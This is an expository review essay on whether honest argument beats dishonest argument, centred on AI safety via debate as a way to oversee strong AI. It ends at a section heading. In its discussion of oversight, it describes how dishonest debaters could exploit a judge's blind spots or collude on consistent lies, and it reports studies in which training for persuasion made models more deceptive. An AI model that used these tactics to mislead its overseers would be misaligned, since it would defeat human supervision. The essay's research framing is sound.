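# Does truth win adversarial debates? Evidence from human argument, contests, courts and experiments

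## What debate is meant to do and how its success is measured

In AI safety research, debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for different answers to a question, and a person who could not have settled the question alone decides which made the better case. Debate is a method of scalable oversight, which aims to let people supervise AI on tasks whose results they cannot check unaided. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

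Debate is meant to address a weakness in how developers train language models. Part of that training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare answers and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one, but once they can't, training rewards whatever looks good to them. Debate adds an opponent whose reward depends on pointing out what the rater missed.

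The method therefore depends on the claim that honest argument beats dishonest argument in front of a human judge. People have long argued before judges, juries and audiences, so much of the evidence on this claim comes from outside AI research. But "beats" can mean several things, and evidence for the claim in one sense may not be evidence for it in another.

### The debate game

Two agents see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The winner is rewarded and the loser is penalized equally, which makes the game zero-sum. Training repeats this game between copies of the same system, much as Go programs have learned by self-play. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

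Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. A judge who stopped there would pick Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one agent has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind.

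The agents follow one line of argument about Alaska and Bali down to a point the judge can settle, without listing everything that matters about the two places. If both agents are strong players and Alice doesn't find a better reply, that is evidence that none exists. Similarly, a beginner at Go cannot evaluate a professional's opening move, but he can count the score at the end of the game, and the winner probably opened well.

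Debate has a mathematical version in which a fast algorithm replaces the human judge. With one agent offering evidence for the algorithm to check, the system can solve the problems in NP, the class whose solutions are easy to verify. With two agents, the algorithm can determine whether the first has a statement that wins against every possible reply from the second. With more turns, optimal play solves every problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that most theorists believe is much larger. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies only, because a person might misjudge the simple statement at the end of a debate, while the algorithm never does. For human judges, they base the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

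### The judge's ability

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, restated the claim as a hypothesis that social scientists could test. The hypothesis is that optimal play in the debate game, which means giving the argument a human finds most convincing, results in true, useful answers. This is demanding because training rewards debaters only for winning. If the most convincing argument available is false, a well-trained debater will use it.

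Which argument convinces depends on the judge. If a judge has a bias but drops it when someone points it out, debate may well leave her with better answers than she would have reached alone. A judge who accepts whatever confirms his bias will end up worse off, because the debaters will learn to appeal to it. Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier for this reason, and they conjecture that it works for judges above some threshold of ability and fails for those below it. They did not know which side of the threshold people fall on.

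They also say that the threshold is only an intuition. The region in between could be very wide, or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short of it on many of them. More recent work with AI judges suggests that the format matters too. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained models on an AI judge's verdicts and found that an extra turn of argument helped more with a weakened judge. With that extra turn, training under the weakened judge nearly reached the accuracy of training under the standard judge with a shorter exchange. So a judge who falls short in a brief debate might do well enough in a longer one.

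### Three meanings of "truth wins"

In its weakest sense, "truth wins" means that the debater defending the correct answer wins more than half the time. A natural measure is the truth advantage, which is how much more often the correct side wins than the incorrect side when both have equal skill, time and information. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, measured it in Elo points, the units of chess ratings. They gave each language model one rating for arguing correct answers and another for arguing incorrect ones, and took the difference.

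Debate helps judges only if the honest side wins more often than the judges would have been right without it. If they would have been right 80 times in 100 with no debate, and the honest side wins 65 debates in 100, the debates have made the judges less accurate even though the honest side won most of them.

Another way to measure success is to compare judges' accuracy after a debate with their unaided accuracy, the share of questions they get right without hearing any advocate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, measured unaided accuracy in a separate condition in which the judge answered alone. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked each judge for an answer before the debate and again afterwards. Asking twice shows how many judges the debate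 corrected and how many it misled. A gain of ten percentage points might mean that debate corrected twelve judges in a hundred and misled two, or that it corrected thirty and misled twenty. The gain is the same, but twenty misled judges show that some lies win debates, and training debaters to win would push them to find such lies.

AI training needs something stronger than a majority of wins for honest debaters or a gain in the judge's accuracy. Honesty has to be the winning strategy for practised advocates facing equally practised opponents, because training reinforces the arguments that win. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) distinguishes a debater's win rate, which training rewards, from the judge's accuracy, which is what the designers want. Debate is useful for training only if raising the win rate doesn't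 lower the judge's accuracy.

The honest side's win rate in debates between random pairs of people doesn't show how often it would beat a trained liar. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the honest side wins 65 of 100 debates between volunteers. In 20 of those debates, the dishonest debater happened on a trick, such as answering every hard question with another question, and the honest side won only 4. It won 61 of the other 80. A trained liar would use the trick every time, and the honest side would then win only one debate in five unless it found a reply. If it did find one, 65% would be too low an estimate.

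Lack of practice is likely to hurt the dishonest side more. Irving and Askell worry that human debaters will be worse at lying than at telling the truth, because they are less inclined to lie or have practiced it less, so an honest win may be misleading. There are techniques to learn. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that manipulative rhetoric moved human verdicts toward whichever side used it, right or wrong. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used experienced university debaters, but still lists as a limitation that they may have missed strong dishonest strategies.

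The OpenAI team that ran debates between people in 2019 adopted a stricter standard. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain that they gave up statistical comparisons with weaker procedures and aimed for judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time, because they wanted honesty to have a "fundamental, systematic advantage". Passing such a test would make it less likely that a better lie exists, but would not prove that none does.

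"Winning strategy" has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, honesty wins whatever the opponent does, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. In the weak form, some honest reply beats every dishonest strategy, but the honest debater may need to find a new reply each time the opponent changes strategy. The theoretical paper *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a debate procedure with the strong property and argues that training toward this property is much more stable in practice.

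### What an informative experiment needs

AI systems in 2019 could not hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments with people as the two debaters and the judge. They listed conditions the task should meet, most of which guard against results where truth appears to win but which mean little.

To score the verdict, experimenters need a correct answer that is known independently of the debate. The false answer has to be plausible, since otherwise the honest side wins however poor the judge is. The debaters should know more than the judge; otherwise one could just ask the judge. The judge must also be able to check some of the facts. If two debaters watch a coin land and the judge doesn't see it, their arguments can't help the judge work out which side came up.

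Finally, the debate should contain no human signs of lying, such as tone of voice, eye contact or the extra time it takes to make something up, because an AI might show none of them. Irving and Askell ran into this problem with their own game, in which two people argue over whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog. The honest player usually won, but a judge could ruin the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, which is easy for someone describing the real picture and hard for someone inventing one. Michael and colleagues noticed that their dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so they showed the judge neither speech until both were finished.

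Irving and Askell admit that their conditions conflict. An answer has to be certain enough to score but still open enough to argue about. People with the expertise to debate a hard question may have no practice at building a coherent false case. Requiring a known answer also makes the experiment less like debate's intended use, which is to handle questions whose answers nobody knows.

### A worked example

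Most experiments also include a comparison, which Michael and colleagues called consultancy, where the judge hears only one advocate. This expert is assigned the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise, and tries to convince the judge, who can ask questions. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, with an adviser who may be trying to mislead. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that it also resembles ordinary chatbot use, where one person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

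In a hypothetical experiment, judges answer 100 questions with two possible answers each. They get 55% right unaided and 65% right after a debate. In consultancy, they get 80% right when the consultant argues for the right answer and 40% when the consultant argues for the wrong one, which averages to 60%.

| Condition | Judge is right | Judge accepts the right answer when someone argues for it | Judge accepts the wrong answer when someone argues for it | Gain from arguing the truth |
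|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 55% | 55% (nobody argues) | 45% (nobody argues) | 10 points |
| Consultancy | 60% on average | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Debate | 65% | 65% | 35% | 30 points |

The honest side wins 65 debates and loses 35. Compared with a coin flip, that is a truth advantage of 30 percentage points, or about 108 Elo points, if the debaters were evenly matched. But 10 of those 30 percentage points come from the judges already leaning toward the truth before anyone spoke.

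Judges do ten points better with debate than unaided. Something in the debates helped, but it may not have been the debaters arguing against each other. If the debaters had read a document that the judge never saw, any quotation from it gave the judge information that the unaided judge lacked. The small machine test in Irving and colleagues' original proposal avoided this problem. The judge was a program that recognised handwritten digits from six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% with random pixels to 74.4% when an honest and a dishonest player took turns choosing them. The judge saw six pixels and picked among all ten digits either way, so only the choice of pixels can explain the difference. Irving and colleagues also report 88.9% accuracy for a version in which the liar had to name a digit in advance and the judge compared only the two digits claimed, which is easier than picking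 one of ten.

Judges are on average five points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but the difference depends on whether the consultant is honest. An honest consultant raises their accuracy from 55% to 80%, while a dishonest one lowers it to 40%. With debate, judges reach 65% without having to know who is lying, which is 15 points lower than with an honest consultant and 25 points higher than with a dishonest one.

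Whether debate works better than consultancy depends on how often the consultant is honest. If the rates of 80% and 40% stayed fixed, consultancy would match debate with a consultant who was right 62.5% of the time, and would beat it with a better one. Kenton and colleagues concede that consultancy is probably a weak comparison because the consultant is wrong half the time. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) note that a judge who believed everything a mostly truthful model said would be very accurate but would exercise no oversight. They propose to score a method by how much more it rewards an advocate for arguing the truth than for arguing a falsehood. The last column of the table is a simple version of that score (theirs uses logarithms), and it stays the same however often the consultant is honest.

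Even debate's five-point lead over consultancy combines two effects, because judges in a debate hear both sides and also hear each side attack the other. Arnesen and colleagues separate these effects with what they call double consultancy, in which the judge reads a one-sided case for each answer and neither advocate sees the other's case. If judges in the example scored 64% under double consultancy, rebuttal would account for only one of the five points.

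A hundred questions are also too few to measure differences of this size reliably. Even if debate made no difference, a study with separate judges in each condition would find a gap of at least ten points between debate and unaided judgment, in either direction, about one time in seven.

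## The view that truth has the advantage

The belief that truth wins an open contest is much older than AI. In 1643 the English Parliament ordered that no book could be printed without a licence, and John Milton attacked the order in *Areopagitica* (1644). Milton claimed that nobody had ever known Truth to lose to Falsehood "in a free and open encounter". He argued that a government that licenses books to protect the truth therefore underrates it. He would not have extended this freedom to Catholicism. He ranked truth's strength second only to God's but did not explain where it comes from.

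John Stuart Mill was more careful in *On Liberty* (1859). He called the saying that truth always triumphs over persecution one of the "pleasant falsehoods", and wrote that the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther and the authorities put it down each time. The advantage he did grant to truth is that people tend to rediscover a true opinion after it has died out, until eventually it reappears at a time when nobody manages to suppress it. That may take centuries, so it is no reason to expect the right side to win a particular debate.

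Mill defended open discussion on other grounds. He argued that an opinion someone wants to silence may be wholly or partly right, and that even a wrong one reminds people why they hold the right one. But he conceded that free discussion often makes partisans more stubborn. He thought the person who benefits is "the calmer and more disinterested bystander", whose position is roughly that of a debate judge.

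### Biased speakers and demanding listeners

Neither Milton nor Mill explained in any detail why a listener would pick the better argument. The cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber offered an evolutionary explanation in *Why do humans reason?* (2011). They first point out that reasoning seems badly designed for helping individuals find the truth, because people mostly look for reasons to believe what they already think and stop at the first one that seems good enough.

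Mercier and Sperber propose that reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people. Listeners gain a lot from what others tell them but risk being misled, so they check who is speaking and whether the message fits what they already believe. A speaker they don't trust can still convince them by starting from premises they accept and showing that rejecting the conclusion would be less coherent than accepting it. On this theory, reasoning is the ability to produce and evaluate such arguments.

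People are biased and lazy when they produce arguments. They defend their own side with the first passable point that comes to mind, and look for a better one only if someone objects. They are stricter when they evaluate other people's arguments. In an interview with the political science blog The Monkey Cage about the pair's book *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), Mercier said that people demand strong arguments before changing their minds, but usually shift at least a little when they meet one. He added that "backfire effects", in which a contrary argument makes people more entrenched, seem to be extremely rare.

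Some of the evidence comes from tasks in which people reason badly until they have a motive to find fault. In the Wason selection task, people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule, and most choose wrongly. Mercier and Sperber cite an experiment by Dawson and colleagues (2002) in which the rule was a stereotype about a group of people. More than half of those who belonged to the group and disliked the stereotype chose correctly, compared with under 20% of everyone else. The task was equally hard for both, so the others apparently lacked a reason to look for counterexamples.

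They cite an experiment by Petty and Cacioppo (1979) as evidence that people evaluate arguments well. Students heard arguments for a compulsory final exam. Some heard strong arguments, such as that graduate schools prefer applicants who have passed one. Others heard weak arguments, such as a graduate student's remark that undergraduates should take such exams because graduate students have to. The students who would have had to take the exam were much more influenced by the strong arguments than by the weak ones.

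If this is right, people who disagree divide the work of reasoning. Each person gathers arguments for one side, often the side they know more about, and leaves the search for flaws to someone who is eager to find them. The bias that keeps someone reasoning alone stuck on a wrong idea then does little harm. Mercier and Sperber point to groups that solve logic problems most of their members fail alone.

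Mercier attached conditions to this in The Monkey Cage. The group should be small, fewer than six or so, because in larger ones discussion turns into a series of short speeches. Its members have to really disagree, since otherwise they pile up arguments for what they all believe and become surer of it. They also need some common interest, such as wanting accurate beliefs. Poker opponents lack one, so nobody can talk a player into folding a straight flush.

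Debate as a method of supervising AI meets the condition on size, and it produces disagreement whenever the two sides defend different answers. But the debaters have no common interest, because one wins only if the other loses. The theory may still hold, because Mercier and Sperber say in their reply to critics that speakers argue for whatever it benefits them to have others believe, and that listeners protect themselves by checking. In that case it may be enough that the judge wants the right answer. Even so, a debater who notices that she is wrong has an incentive to keep quiet because she is rewarded for winning, whereas a member of a cooperative group could admit the mistake.

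The judge must also start the debate fairly open-minded. In an experiment by Lord and colleagues (1979), supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies with nearly identical methods and opposite results, and each side rated the study that contradicted its view as much worse. Mercier and Sperber explain that these people already had an opinion and were producing arguments for it rather than really evaluating the studies. That explanation may save the theory, but it doesn't help a debater whose judge does the same thing.

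### Objections and replies

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the 2011 article with commentaries by other researchers. Several commentators doubted that people are good at evaluating arguments, the part of the theory that matters most for debate. The psychologist Christopher Wolfe cited research in which 37% of college students failed to reject unsupported arguments. In one of his own experiments, people agreed more with a claim when it came with an absurd reason than when it came with no reason. One of the absurd arguments was that Paul should walk to the store because exercise can lead to immortality. The philosopher Maralee Harrell reported that untrained students can find an argument's conclusion but, without prompting, are poor at finding its premises or explaining how they support the conclusion.

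Mercier and Sperber replied that most of these studies test knowledge about arguments, and that people can argue well without it, just as they can speak fluently without knowing what a verb is. This is a reasonable answer to Harrell but a weaker one to Wolfe's 37%, because a judge has to reject unsupported arguments. They answered the point about absurd reasons by citing Langer and colleagues (1978), who found that empty reasons mostly lost their effect when more was at stake. If so, a judge has to care about the verdict, and someone paid by the hour to judge hundreds of debates may not.

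Uleman, Kressel and Rim called the evidence from persuasion experiments circular, because researchers label arguments strong or weak according to how they did in earlier tests. Mercier and Sperber answered that the strong arguments really are better, because statistics on graduates' salaries support an exam better than an appeal to a tradition dating back to the ancient Greeks. That seems right, but nobody in these experiments knew whether the exam was a good idea. The experiments therefore show that motivated listeners prefer better support, but not whether they prefer true conclusions.

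Robert Sternberg emphasized this gap. He wrote that an argument from incomplete evidence can be strong and still be wrong, as anyone knows who has seen a lawyer get a guilty client acquitted. John Opfer and Vladimir Sloutsky cited a classroom study, Levin and Druyan (1993), in which children discussed science problems that people often misunderstand. The children who were confidently wrong persuaded those who reasoned better.

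In reply, Mercier and Sperber denied that confidence explains how groups reach the right answer, because some groups do better than their best member. But they accepted that the best available arguments sometimes point the wrong way. Geologists who rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, for example, reasoned well from what was known at the time. Mercier and Sperber wrote that their own theory does not predict that groups will always decide better, only that reasoning works better in a genuine debate. This concession matters to anyone who hopes to use debate to find the truth, because even an excellent judge will pick the wrong side if the available evidence favours it.

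Other commentators found the theory inconsistent. Peter Godfrey-Smith and Kritika Yegnashankaran asked why discussion leads people to change their minds if they reason in order to persuade, since it should then only make them quicker at defending themselves. Drew Khlentzos and Bruce Stevenson suggested, more simply, that groups succeed because their members all want the correct solution and hear more hypotheses and reasons than they would alone. Mercier and Sperber replied that the first objection arose because their article had said much more about producing arguments than about evaluating them. They said arguing could never have evolved if listeners were unable to tell good arguments from bad. To the second objection, they answered that people who work alone also want the correct solution and still fail.

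*Collectivized Intellectualism*, a later critique by Wald and Smith, keeps most of the psychology but changes the evolutionary story. Wald and Smith argue that reasoning did evolve to improve each individual's knowledge, but that it does so when people use it together, much as a wolf hunts in a pack to feed itself. This hardly affects whether truth wins debates, since both theories imply that people reason better together. Wald and Smith also argue that a small mistake early in a long chain of reasoning can grow into a large one, and that a second person is likely to catch it because two people rarely make the same mistake. Discussion should therefore help least with mistakes that nearly everyone makes, such as the misconceptions in Levin and Druyan's science problems.

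### Why a lie should be easier to attack

Irving and colleagues expected honesty to win for a different reason, namely that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. A liar has to make a false account fit every fact the judge can check, whereas a true account already fits. Each answer the liar gives adds another claim that has to fit, and the opponent needs to find only one that doesn't. Irving and colleagues therefore want a debater to be able to win by refuting a single point, even if the other side has made several. In competitive debating, by contrast, speakers lose credit for points they leave unanswered. Irving and colleagues admit that judges may find their rule unnatural, and may go on believing an emotionally convincing point after the opponent has exposed a different one as misleading.

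The argument is strongest in arithmetic. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about how many prime numbers there are below some very large number, with a judge who can add, subtract and check whether one number is prime. In a small version, suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. She has to give a count for each half of the range, and if her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too. She says four up to 8, which is true, and three from 9 to 16, which is false.

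Bob picks the false half, and Alice has to split it again. She says there is one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob picks 13 to 16. She now says there is one in 13 and 14, and one in 15 and 16. Bob picks the last pair, and Alice has to claim that 15 or 16 is prime. The judge can see that neither is, and never has to count the primes. It takes four halvings to expose her, and with a billion numbers it would take about thirty.

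The game with the hidden picture of a cat or a dog applies the same idea to ordinary language. The debaters can say anything and draw rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background. Each debater may also reveal one pixel of the real picture per game, and this is the only thing they cannot lie about.

Irving and colleagues give an example in which the picture shows a cat. Alice, who is honest, says that the middle of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit that there is an eye there, so he says that the picture shows a dog playing in grass and that the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that there should then also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now has to make up an explanation for those spots too. They disagree about smaller and smaller areas until the dispute comes down to one pixel, which Alice reveals. Often she won't need to reveal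 it, because if she states the pixel's colour and Bob doesn't use his own reveal to prove her wrong, he has in effect admitted that she is right.

In informal games, Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie against people who knew how to play. They left proper experiments for later, and noted that someone could accept the result in debates about cats and dogs but still doubt that debate works for complex moral questions. A year later, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell were more doubtful. They could not tell whether the result was real or an artifact that would disappear once AI systems did the debating, and they were wary of running the full experiment without help from professional study designers.

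Even with a perfect liar, the argument works only if the honest side can show the judge the fact that contradicts the lie. In the machine experiment with handwritten digits, the players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, never the black background. Lies that turned a 5 into an 8, or a 4 into a 9, were especially successful. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because an honest player couldn't show the judge black pixels where an 8 would have had white ones.

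The lie also has to be false at some particular point. Irving and colleagues give a counterexample, a long simulation in which chance plays a part at every step. A dishonest debater could choose the chance events so that each step looks plausible while the final result is wildly improbable. The opponent can keep halving the simulation without ever finding a step that is clearly wrong. Irving and colleagues did not have a general solution.

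Finally, the honest debater has to know what the judge has misunderstood. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell describe an informal debate in theoretical computer science about whether two classes of problems are probably equal. The layperson who sat in believed the liar because they had misunderstood the question. The misunderstanding would have been easy to correct, but the honest debater didn't know about it and spent the debate answering the opponent. Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout their next debate.

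## The view that persuasion favours skill over truth

Long before Milton declared that the better case wins, people doubted it. In Plato's *Gorgias* (translated by W. R. M. Lamb, 1925), Gorgias, a famous teacher of public speaking, tells Socrates that he has often gone with a doctor to see a patient who refused medicine or surgery, and persuaded the patient when the doctor couldn't. He adds that if an orator and a doctor competed before a city's assembly for the post of physician, the orator would get it.

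When Socrates asks whom the orator convinces, Gorgias concedes that the orator beats the doctor only before a crowd, meaning people who don't know about medicine. They also agree that speeches in courts and assemblies produce belief without knowledge, since nobody could teach so many people such important matters in a short time. The judge in an AI debate is in a similar position to these audiences.

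But Gorgias's examples are weaker than he suggests. At the bedside, he argued for the treatment the doctor recommended, so his skill helped the right side. In the assembly, a trained speaker faces an untrained one, whereas AI debate usually pits a system against a copy of itself. According to the more serious modern objections, a lie can have the advantage even when both advocates are equally skilled.

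### Long truths and short lies

A false claim can be short and attractive while the explanation of why it is false is long. *Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate*, a blog post that summarises a conversation with John Wentworth, uses the minimum wage as an example. The simple case for it takes two sentences: many people work hard and barely earn enough to live on, so employers should have to pay a fair wage. According to the post, this argument is mistaken, though better ones may exist. Explaining the mistake would mean teaching supply and demand and then showing that they apply here, which might take a slim textbook. A dishonest debater could then look for faults anywhere in the textbook.

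Suppose a true argument has 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of surviving an attack. If the opponent attacks every step and the outcomes are independent, the whole argument stands 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the time. A false argument with three steps, each with an 80% chance of surviving, stands 0.8³, or 51%, of the time. The true argument fails more often even though each of its steps is only a quarter as likely to fail. To do as well as the false one, its steps would need to survive almost 97% of the time.

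A commenter on the post replied that long arguments are less likely to be sound, because any step might be wrong, so a judge should distrust them. That is good advice for someone who doesn't know whether the steps are true. In the example, however, all 20 steps are true, and the 5% is the chance that the opponent talks the judge out of a step. A judge who discounts long arguments will do badly on questions whose answers take a long time to explain, which are probably the questions where judges most need help.

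Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, found the same problem in a mathematical model. Their debaters take turns revealing single facts and cannot lie about them. The judge draws correct conclusions from each fact but will hear only a limited number. Suppose the honest debater correctly claims that ten coin tosses all came up heads. Proving this requires revealing all ten results, while the opponent only has to talk about something else. If each debater has five turns, the judge sees five heads, puts the chance that the other five are also heads at 1 in 32, and concludes that the true claim is almost certainly false.

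In this model, truth wins if each debater has at least as many turns as there are relevant facts. If there is even one more relevant fact than each debater has turns, the outcome can be completely wrong in the worst case. A liar can also stall by revealing a fact that looks damning but has an innocent explanation. The honest debater must then use one or more turns to explain it, and the judge may run out of patience before hearing the rest of the case.

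### Defending only the step under attack

The judge in this model oddly ignores the fact that the debaters choose which evidence to show. A more suspicious judge would notice that the debater who denies that there are ten heads has never shown a tail. The honest debater could also challenge the opponent to name a coin that isn't heads. If the opponent names the seventh coin, the honest debater wins by revealing just that coin. Kovařík and Carey left such general claims out of their model, but they think debate probably needs them to succeed.

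Irving and colleagues rely on this reply. They imagine a debate about a proof that runs to thousands of pages, in mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice says the first mistake is a lemma on page 1729. Bob answers that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition, and they continue until the dispute comes down to an inference simple enough for the judge to check. Alice has committed herself to where the first mistake is, so she can't then move on to another lemma, and Bob never has to defend the rest of the proof.

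If the liar may attack only one of the 20 true steps, the true argument stands 95% of the time. The false argument stands 80% of the time when the honest side is also limited to attacking one step, so the true argument is again more likely to survive.

But this assumes that the liar can't predict which step the judge will get wrong. Suppose the judge has fixed blind spots, and each true step has a 5% chance of falling into one, in which case the judge will reject it however well the honest side defends it. A 20-step argument then has a 64% chance of containing at least one such step, and a liar who knows the blind spots needs only one attack to defeat it. If the honest side also knows which false steps the judge will reject, the false argument is back at 51%. So the reply works if the judge's mistakes are unpredictable, or if more debate corrects them, but not if advocates can learn to exploit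 them.

The reply also works best for arguments that fail if a single step is wrong. Many arguments combine a lot of evidence, none of it decisive. In an example from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Say there are 99 papers and Alice claims that 66 of them qualify. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers qualify, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Bob has about a one in four chance of catching her by checking one of the 66 at random, and about a 95% chance if he checks ten.

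If Alice claims the support of only 50 papers out of 99, one bad paper is enough to overturn her conclusion, and Bob may have to check all 50 to find it. The proposed procedure therefore lets Bob win by showing that her argument is this fragile. This spares honest critics an impossible search, but Alice can't use the argument even when exactly 50 papers really do support her, and would need to find a sturdier one.

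None of this helps if nobody can find the bad step, which *Debate update* describes as a frequent problem in debates between people.

### What competition selects for

Everything so far depends on the opponent making the right attack. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Beth Barnes of the OpenAI debate team said that a win is evidence for an answer only if the losing debater raised all the relevant criticisms. Training should make debaters good at raising them, because those who miss a strong criticism lose.

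*Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate* compares debate to an efficient market. In such a market, the price of a good equals the cost of producing one more, because a seller who charges more loses customers to a cheaper rival. Similarly, a debater who doesn't use the most convincing argument loses to one who does. The post then gives a hypothetical case in which customers misjudge their own wants, expecting three times as much enjoyment from a lollipop as they will get.

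Suppose a lollipop costs 50 cents to make and gives 20 cents' worth of enjoyment, but buyers expect 60 cents' worth. Competition brings the price down to 50 cents, and people buy. Each sale leaves the buyer 30 cents worse off, even though the market is working perfectly. Better sellers wouldn't help, because the loss comes from buyers overestimating how much they'll enjoy the lollipop.

Debaters compete to convince a judge. If some false argument would convince her more than the best true reply, good enough debaters will find it, and she will get the question wrong. Debate is fully reliable only if no such questions exist. The post says they may be too rare to matter in practice, but its outlook is pessimistic, based on what it describes as a few minutes' thought.

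One commenter objected that every way of forming beliefs depends on starting assumptions that might be wrong. That is true, but most ways don't involve an expert who gains by finding the wrong assumptions.

Irving and colleagues point out that their debaters, unlike lawyers, choose which answer to defend and may both choose the same one. Neither has to lie, so both should tell the truth if it is easier to defend, though both could also defend a falsehood if it is more convincing. They admit that training an AI to be as convincing as possible sounds like training it to deceive. They considered rewarding both debaters for acting honestly, but without a prior definition of honesty, the two could collude on consistent lies. Even honesty may not be enough, because a debater can reach the right verdict and still choose and frame true claims to serve some other aim (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026, *When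 Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*).

There is some evidence that training for approval makes models less truthful. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The audience compared two messages about the same product, candidate or news story, and the model learned from the one the majority preferred. El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, but misleading content usually became more common. The rate of disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8% for one model, but fell from 7.8% to as little as 5.5% for the other.

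El and Zou also showed people product descriptions that one model wrote before and after training. The participants preferred the later version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. Misrepresentation in that model's sales pitches rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%, so false claims can explain very little of the preference. The model probably learned mostly to write better advertising. This is better evidence that audiences reward skill than that they reward lies.

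Other studies also support this view. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF made a language model more likely to assert claims it had little internal confidence in. Deceptive claims increased most where the model had no information about the truth. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents that adapted their strategies only to win became more deceptive. Agents steered toward honesty could still win, but they needed more intense rhetoric.

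These results are weaker evidence about debate than they seem, because RLHF has no opponent and in El and Zou's experiment neither side could reply to the other's message, which made it closer to double consultancy. When Arnesen and colleagues trained models to win actual debates, judges became more accurate. There is clearly a gap between what is true and what convinces when nobody can reply, but an opponent may narrow it.

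### What debaters think of debating

Competitive debating has rewarded winning for generations, and former debaters disagree about the results. Several argued online after supporters of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to try to do the most good, organised a debating tournament. One critic complained that speakers in American policy debate talk too fast for anyone to understand. Another participant explained that opponents who can't follow an argument fail to answer it and lose.

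The critic also said that many policy debates aren't about the topic. One successful college debater apparently won several rounds by telling stories about pirates for most of his speech, then arguing that debating was so broken that the time was better spent learning facts about pirates. In the critic's own school debates, nobody spoke fast, but people relied on terrible studies that opponents could rarely challenge. Some deliberately kept an argument unclear until the last minute, when it was too late for opponents to reply.

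The critic worried mainly that debating seemed to have no defence against competitors who would use any tactic that won. Speed alone was a smaller concern, since a court might work perfectly well with everyone talking at two or three times the normal rate. Another debater's account of the American formats gives the worry about tactics some support. Lincoln–Douglas debate began in the 1980s as a return to commonsense questions about values, but speed-reading and arguments that debate itself is racist or sexist took hold there too. Public Forum debate followed in 2002, and this debater thinks it has stayed healthy.

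Defenders answered that the critic was blaming all debating for the faults of a few formats. The tournament used British Parliamentary rules, which ask judges to decide as an ordinary intelligent voter would, one who is well informed but not a specialist and isn't convinced by sophistry. An experienced judge of this format had hardly ever seen speakers attack debating instead of the motion, and said that the tricks in the critic's school debates would have failed. A debater from another league, where speakers did challenge each other's studies, credited lay judges who dislike nonsense and speed, but admitted that their decisions can be biased.

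The experienced judge also said that debating had taught useful habits, such as listening closely enough to restate an opponent's case, finding the disagreement that would settle a question, and distrusting the feeling of conviction. Better debaters had thoroughly convinced the judge of a claim, and then others had convinced the judge of the opposite. This experience supports the critics' view, because if skilled speakers can win a listener over to each side in turn, the listener's final opinion depends on who spoke last.

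Kovařík and Carey describe a similar failure in their model. In their example, a judge must decide whether an odd number of coins came up heads, when heads are rare. She always expects no more heads, so she is confident after each speech, then changes her mind when the next one reveals another head. They suggest checking how much the result depends on who speaks first. If it depends a lot, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth.

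The experienced judge also conceded that fifteen minutes of preparation leaves little room for evidence, that judges sometimes reward lines that merely please the crowd, and that debaters rarely gain by admitting they have lost a point. Nobody in the discussion had figures on how often the better speaker won with the weaker case, and people's memories of their own debates can't supply them. Most motions have no known answer anyway, and organisers assign the sides.

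Another former debater defended assigning sides, saying that people who must argue for a position think of arguments they would have missed as neutral inquirers. The audience may therefore understand the question better, even if the wrong side wins.

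## The view that the rules and the judge decide

Economists who study persuasion usually specify what each advocate knows, what each can prove and how the judge draws conclusions, and then work out who wins. On this view, truth has no general advantage over falsehood, because whether it wins depends on the rules and the judge. Milton and Gorgias could therefore both be right about different contests.

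### Facts that nobody can forge

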